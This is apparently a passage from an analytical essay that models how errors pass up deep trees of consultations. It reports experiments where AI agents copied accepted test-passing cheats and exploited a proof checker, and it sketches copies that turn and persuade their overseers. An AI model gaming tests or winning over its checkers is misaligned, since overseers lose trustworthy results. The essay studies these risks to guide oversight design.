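Some figures for error growth are easy to misread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. These numbers estimate the extra work caused by poor coordination, but the teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Results varied widely by task. With a coordinator, the failure rate on financial analysis fell from 65% to 37%, but independent agents raised the failure rate on a planning game from 43% to 83%. Each step of the game depended on the last, so dividing it up gained little.

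An error in the original question travels down the tree instead of up. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (Bao, 2026) tested question-answering systems on spoken questions that speech-recognition software had transcribed with errors. The most complicated system searched several times and followed links between names. On three sets of questions, the transcription errors reduced its accuracy by 36% to 67% more than they reduced the simplest system's. Often the software had got a name wrong, and the later searches then built on that name. But the complicated system still gave better answers to the wrongly transcribed questions than the simple one did, because it was more accurate to begin with, so its greater sensitivity to errors may be worth accepting.

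Modest checks can make a large difference when people repeat them at every level. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), a company's study of its own product, estimates that an automatic check on spreadsheets caught about 20% of failed tasks and fixed about 75% of those, so it repaired about 15% of all failures. If a check like this reduced *s* from 0.2 to 0.17 throughout the tree, the expected number of errors at the root would fall from about 1,000ε to about 290ε. Getting below the threshold would require repairing more than half of the failures. The choice of checker also mattered, as a small, separately trained model rescued six tasks, while the model that had written the spreadsheets rescued only two when it checked its own work.

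*From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports that a single planted error could cause widespread failure in popular systems for running teams of agents. A filter that traced claims back through the agents' messages kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. A filter like this could lower *s* without changing how the agents divide the work.

### Failures that recruit the parent

All of this assumes that an error is passive, like two swapped digits. A copy who has stopped cooperating may win over the parent, who then tries to win over the next person up, so *s* may stay close to 1 all the way to the root. With an *s* of 0.9, the expected number of bad-faith failures reaching the root is about 440 million times ε.

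A corrupted parent can also send harmful questions back down to the other copies. The pass-up model doesn't include this, although such questions could corrupt the copies that someone higher up might ask for a second opinion.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured a mild form of recruitment in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when they worked alone. On teams, where agents could read their teammates' earlier work, 4% cheated after seeing only honest work, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that the tests had accepted.

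In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw the cheats in the team's records still cheated. In an amplification tree, a parent also has to read a bad answer before rejecting it. If reading it were enough to corrupt 34% of parents, *bs* would be 3.4 in a tree with ten subquestions per question.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. After Vaid planted one cheater, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

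Some of the findings are more hopeful for a tree:

- Warnings worked well when nothing had marked the cheat as accepted. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent warned them and only 2 after a second warning.
- Starting afresh helped. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, but the difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.
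- Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

The last result suggests that recruitment depends heavily on who is reading. The set-up also gave agents an unusually strong reason to cheat, since no honest program could pass. Most parents in a tree would have no such reason to adopt a bad answer. But the cheats in these experiments were only lines of code that nobody had written to persuade the reader. A message from a copy trying to win its parent over might be more persuasive.

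### Proof checkers as barriers

The surest way to stop an error is to have something other than a person decide whether a result goes further. Formal mathematics uses a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Reservoir's *unsorry* page describes a project that keeps a list of statements that need proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Agents try to prove these statements, and a proof becomes part of the shared work only if Lean's core checking program accepts it.

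With such a barrier, agents can be quite unreliable without producing a false theorem. If 1% of the 2.7 million messages in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project had contained a mistake, none of those 27,000 mistakes could have made the checked proof invalid. The team that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had the same protection. For a false step, *s* is practically zero, even though a proof needs every step. Mistakes still waste time and may prevent the team from finishing.

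The checker can't verify that the theorem matches what people meant, so a person still has to make sure that the statement and its definitions are right. This is far less work than checking millions of messages. The checker itself must also be sound.

In a Google DeepMind experiment, tbreak reports, researchers gave 100 agents 71 unproved conjectures and a lightweight checker. One agent found a gap that let it pass off a trivial statement as a conjecture. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the fakes and learned the method. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Other agents examined the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, but the checker kept accepting the fakes.

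Agents learned from the checker's approval that the trick worked, so the checker helped spread the trick it was meant to block. This matches Vaid's finding that agents were much more likely to copy a cheat marked as accepted. A tree that relies on an automatic checker should therefore have a second, different one, and should add answers to a shared library only after both checkers have accepted them.

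When no program can check a whole answer, a program could still check parts of it, such as the arithmetic in an economic forecast. That would lower *s* for those parts only.

### Planting errors to measure *s*

Researchers could measure *s* directly with a version of Yu and colleagues' paired design. They would build small trees on real problems and have experts identify consultations in which all the subanswers were right. A fresh copy of the model would repeat each of these twice, once with the original subanswers and once with one replaced by a wrong answer. The difference between the two error rates is *s*.

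The wrong answers should come from consultations that went wrong on their own, because invented mistakes might make a tree look safer than it is. In one of Vaid's experiments, 48 of 84 agents copied cheats that other agents had written, but only 11 of 84 copied cheats that the experimenters had written.

A thousand pairs would give a rough estimate. If the true value were 0.1, the researchers would usually measure between 0.08 and 0.12. With ten subquestions, their estimate of *bs* would then be between 0.8 and 1.2, and their estimate of the number of errors reaching the root of a nine-level tree would be between about 4 and 26 times ε. Ten thousand pairs would narrow the range for errors at the root to between about 8 and 13 times ε.

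People should handle some consultations too. They would remember a question they had already answered, so each person would see only one version, chosen at random. Two thousand fifteen-minute consultations would take one person about a quarter of a working year, or a small team a few weeks. If people caught many more errors than the model, engineers would know that some of the human ability to check had been lost in training.

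The researchers should repeat the measurement with the same wrong belief planted in all ten subanswers, since this did far more damage in Yu and colleagues' teams. They should also have a model write some of the wrong answers, instructing it to persuade the parent. Those trials would need to run in isolation, with other models reading the results first, because a message that persuades a model might also persuade a person.

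Finally, they should plant errors three levels below the root and let the tree run. If *s* is 0.1 for a single level, about one error in a thousand should reach the top, so 100,000 runs would produce about a hundred cases. A much higher number would mean errors become harder to catch as they rise, perhaps because each parent restates them more convincingly or because some parents have changed sides. The pass-up model would then be too optimistic, and the researchers would have to measure *s* separately at each level.

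## A worked estimate for a tree of a billion consultations

Nobody has measured the four disputed quantities in a deep tree of human consultations, but a calculation with assumed values shows why people who accept the same arithmetic can expect opposite results.

The tree described at the start has ten subquestions per person and nine levels below the root, which makes 1,111,111,111 consultations. Suppose chance failures occur in one consultation in a million, and one question in 100 million is a bad input. These rates are illustrative. People make honest mistakes far more often than once in a million consultations, so both figures are best read as rates for loss of good faith.

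Let *c* be the rate of chance failures, *a* the rate of bad inputs among ordinary questions, and *k* the bits of drift between ordinary questions and those in the tree. The expected number of failures that reach the root is then at most about

*F* = (*c* + 2^*k* *a*) × [1 + *bs* + (*bs*)² + … + (*bs*)^*d*].

The first factor is the failure rate of a single consultation, assuming the worst case in which each bit of drift doubles the share of bad inputs. The second is the pass-up sum. A vote of three independent copies replaces *c* with about 3*c*² but leaves *a* unchanged, since a bad input makes all three fail. When *F* is far below 1, *F* is also roughly the probability that the final answer is wrong.

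### Five cases

| Case | Votes of three | Pass-up probability (*s*) | Drift | Chance failures in the tree | Bad inputs in the tree | Chance that the root is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 1 | None | 1,100 | 11 | Practically 100% |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | None | 0.003 | 11 | Over 99.99% |
| 3 | Yes | 0.05 | None | 0.003 | 11 | 0.000002% |
| 4 | Yes | 0.05 | 20 bits | 0.003 | Up to 12 million | Up to 2% |
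| 5 | Yes | 0.2 | 20 bits | 0.003 | Up to 12 million | No assurance (*F* is about 11) |

Case 1 is the pessimist's naive tree. Any failure anywhere ruins the answer, and there are more than a thousand of them.

In Case 2, three copies handle every question and vote. Chance failures drop from 1,100 per tree to about one in every 300 trees, but the 11 bad inputs remain, and any one of them is enough to make the tree fail. Failure is therefore nearly certain, assuming bad inputs are spread evenly over problems. If one problem in a thousand led to 11,000 bad inputs and the rest led to none, the average would still be 11, but 99.9% of trees would have none.

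Case 3 has the same 11 bad inputs, but a wrong subanswer spoils its parent's answer only one time in twenty. An error on the bottom level must pass through nine people to reach the final answer, which happens about once in 500 billion times. The final answer is wrong about once in 50 million trees. Someone who expects Case 3 can agree with the pessimist that the tree will contain failures and still trust the result.

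Case 4 adds 20 bits of drift, all toward questions the person fails on. Irving worries about this kind of drift when trained debaters choose the questions. Bad inputs now make up about 1% of the tree, but the root is wrong only about 2% of the time because parents still stop most errors.

Case 5 is the same as Case 4 except that *s* is 0.2 instead of 0.05. That makes *bs* equal to 2, so errors multiply as they move up the tree. *F* comes to about 11, which is too large to be a probability and gives no reason to think the root will be right, though it doesn't prove that the root will be wrong.

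### Which quantity matters most

With votes of three and the same failure rates, *F* depends on *s* and drift as follows:

| Pass-up probability (*s*) | No drift | 10 bits | 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.000002% | 0.002% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.00001% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.001% | 1% | No assurance |
| 0.5 | 2% | No assurance | No assurance |
| 1 | No assurance | No assurance | No assurance |

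*F* is most sensitive to *s*. Doubling the rate of bad inputs doubles *F*, as does one more bit of drift. But doubling *s* from 0.05 to 0.1 multiplies *F* by 5, and doubling it again multiplies *F* by about 100.

However, the rate of bad inputs is the most uncertain figure in this estimate, and one in 100 million is near the pessimistic end of Christiano's range of guesses. If the true rate were one in 10²⁰, neither drift nor *s* would be much of a concern, because bad inputs would reach the root only about once in 86,000 trees even with 20 bits of drift and an *s* of 1.

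More voting is wasted effort in nearly all of these cases. Votes of three are worthwhile in Case 3, where they reduce the risk from two in a million to two in 100 million. In Case 4 they reduce it only from 2.0953% to 2.0951%, and in Cases 2 and 5 they don't change the conclusion. Going from three voters to five would add more than two billion consultations and make no visible difference in any case, because bad inputs already cause almost all the remaining risk. Checks that lower *s* would be a better use of that effort.

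Voting helps more if we count honest mistakes. If people make them in 1% of consultations and *s* is 0.05, voting among independent copies would cut the risk of a wrong final answer from 2% to 0.06%. If 30% of the mistakes repeat, as they did for the fingerprint examiners, voting would cut the risk only to between 0.6% and 1.4%. Neither estimate includes Wentworth's concern that the person at the root may not convey what they want. If that happened one time in ten, it would far outweigh the other risks in Case 3.

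The best place for extra care also depends on *s*. In Case 4, protecting just the root and the ten consultations below it from bad inputs would reduce the risk from 2% to about 0.5%, but in Case 5 it would barely reduce the risk.

Some evidence from small teams of AI agents suggests that targeted help works. Yu and colleagues used their measurements to find the agent whose work had deteriorated most for reasons other than errors further upstream. Giving that agent retrieved evidence raised the team's accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens.

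### How realistic is a low pass-up probability?

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) measured something similar to *s* in 600 records of AI research agents at work. When a search returned ten results, the agent's next message mentioned about 35% of them. If parents passed on wrong subanswers at that rate, *F* would be about 0.1% with no drift and above 1 with 10 bits of drift. But the paper counted search results of all kinds, not only wrong ones, and an agent can mention a result without believing it.

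He's model also shows that a low *s* can be a bad sign. If each of the *b* items a person receives has a 1/*b* chance of getting into their summary, then on average exactly one item reaches the root, whatever the tree's size and shape. If *s* is 0.05 only because people ignore 95% of what they receive, the tree resists errors by discarding nearly all its work, and of the billion answers on the bottom level, an average of 0.002 answers would reach the root. Case 3 is useful only if people reject wrong answers far more often than right ones.

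### What the calculation leaves out

The formula considers wrong answers one at a time, but a parent may receive several. Suppose each wrong subanswer has its own independent chance *s* of spoiling the parent's answer. If *q* is the probability that a subanswer is wrong and ε is the parent's own failure rate, the parent is wrong with probability

1 − (1 − ε)(1 − *sq*)¹⁰.

Applying this level by level from the bottom still gives about 2% for Case 4. For Case 5 it gives 82%, so the tree is unreliable under this assumption.

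Wrong answers that support one another could be much worse. If each parent catches 95% of lone errors but always believes a claim that two subanswers share, 512 (2⁹) wrong answers on the bottom level are enough to make the root wrong, provided they sit in pairs under the right parents. In Case 3 the bottom level contains ten bad inputs on average. If they came in groups of 512 in exactly this pattern, about 2% of trees would fail, a million times the original estimate. Accidents would hardly ever produce such a pattern, but an attacker might. Agents that keep reusing one another's text might also come to share an error, which *From Spark to Fire* calls false consensus when it becomes widespread and persists.

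Drift may also vary by level. Case 4 assumes 20 bits at every level, including the root. If the root question is ordinary and drift rises evenly to 20 bits at the bottom, *F* falls from 2% to about 0.004%, because the strangest questions are far from the root and few of their errors reach it. In Case 5 the same change lowers *F* only from 11 to 6. OpenAI's book-summary project had its strangest inputs near the top, and for a tree like that the original 2% is the closer estimate.

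A more serious omission is that *s* may be much higher for bad inputs than for chance failures, since a copy who has changed sides can try to persuade the parent. If *s* is 0.9 for those failures, the root in Case 3 is wrong more than 98% of the time, even with no drift and only 11 bad inputs. Even without an attempt at persuasion, a parent who is a copy of the child may find the same unsound argument convincing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents built on the same model share blind spots and are therefore worse at correcting errors they receive. An *s* of 0.05 measured with swapped digits would therefore be a poor guide to *s* for bad inputs.

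### Uncertainty about the inputs

A careful preliminary test can miss the failures that matter most. Before the million-move puzzle described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 random moves. Each run should have contained about 22 errors, and no move went wrong in both. This was good evidence that most errors didn't repeat. But the full puzzle included the move that needed 18 votes, and a random sample of 10,000 had a 1% chance of containing it. If such steps were equally common in a tree of a billion consultations, the tree would contain about a thousand of them.

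Errors in the estimates can also be linked. Suppose researchers measure both the rate of bad inputs and *s* with the same AI checker, which misses half the wrong answers. Both quantities are then twice as large as they appear, and *F* in Case 4 is 21% instead of 2%.

Using the average value of *s* when *s* is uncertain can badly understate the risk of a wrong final answer. Suppose *s* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The pass-up sum is 10 at the average *s* of 0.1, but it averages about 119 over the whole range, because high values of *s* raise the sum far more than low values reduce it. In Case 3, the chance of a wrong final answer would be about twelve times the chance calculated from the average *s*. Using average drift causes the same problem. If drift is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 bits, bad inputs increase by an average factor of about 76,000, compared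 with 1,024 at the average drift of 10 bits.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses almost the same numbers to discuss why we see no alien civilisations. Nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2, multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star. Using the average of each factor gives one in a billion, or 100 cases in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, with practically no chance of an empty galaxy. Drawing each factor at random instead leaves the galaxy empty 21% of the time.

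The expected number of cases in their example stays at 100 because the nine factors vary independently. Likewise, if each level of a tree had its own independent *s*, the average pass-up sum would still be 10. It rises to 119 when one unknown *s* applies to the whole tree, so that a tree with careless parents at one level has them at every level.

The difference is greatest when you are unsure which side of the dispute is right. Suppose you think there is a 90% chance that *s* is 0.05 for bad inputs and a 10% chance that it is 0.9. The average is 0.135, and using it in Case 3 gives a failure probability of about one in two million. Calculating the failure probability for each value of *s* and then averaging gives almost 10%, nearly all of it from the possibility that corrupted copies usually persuade their parents.
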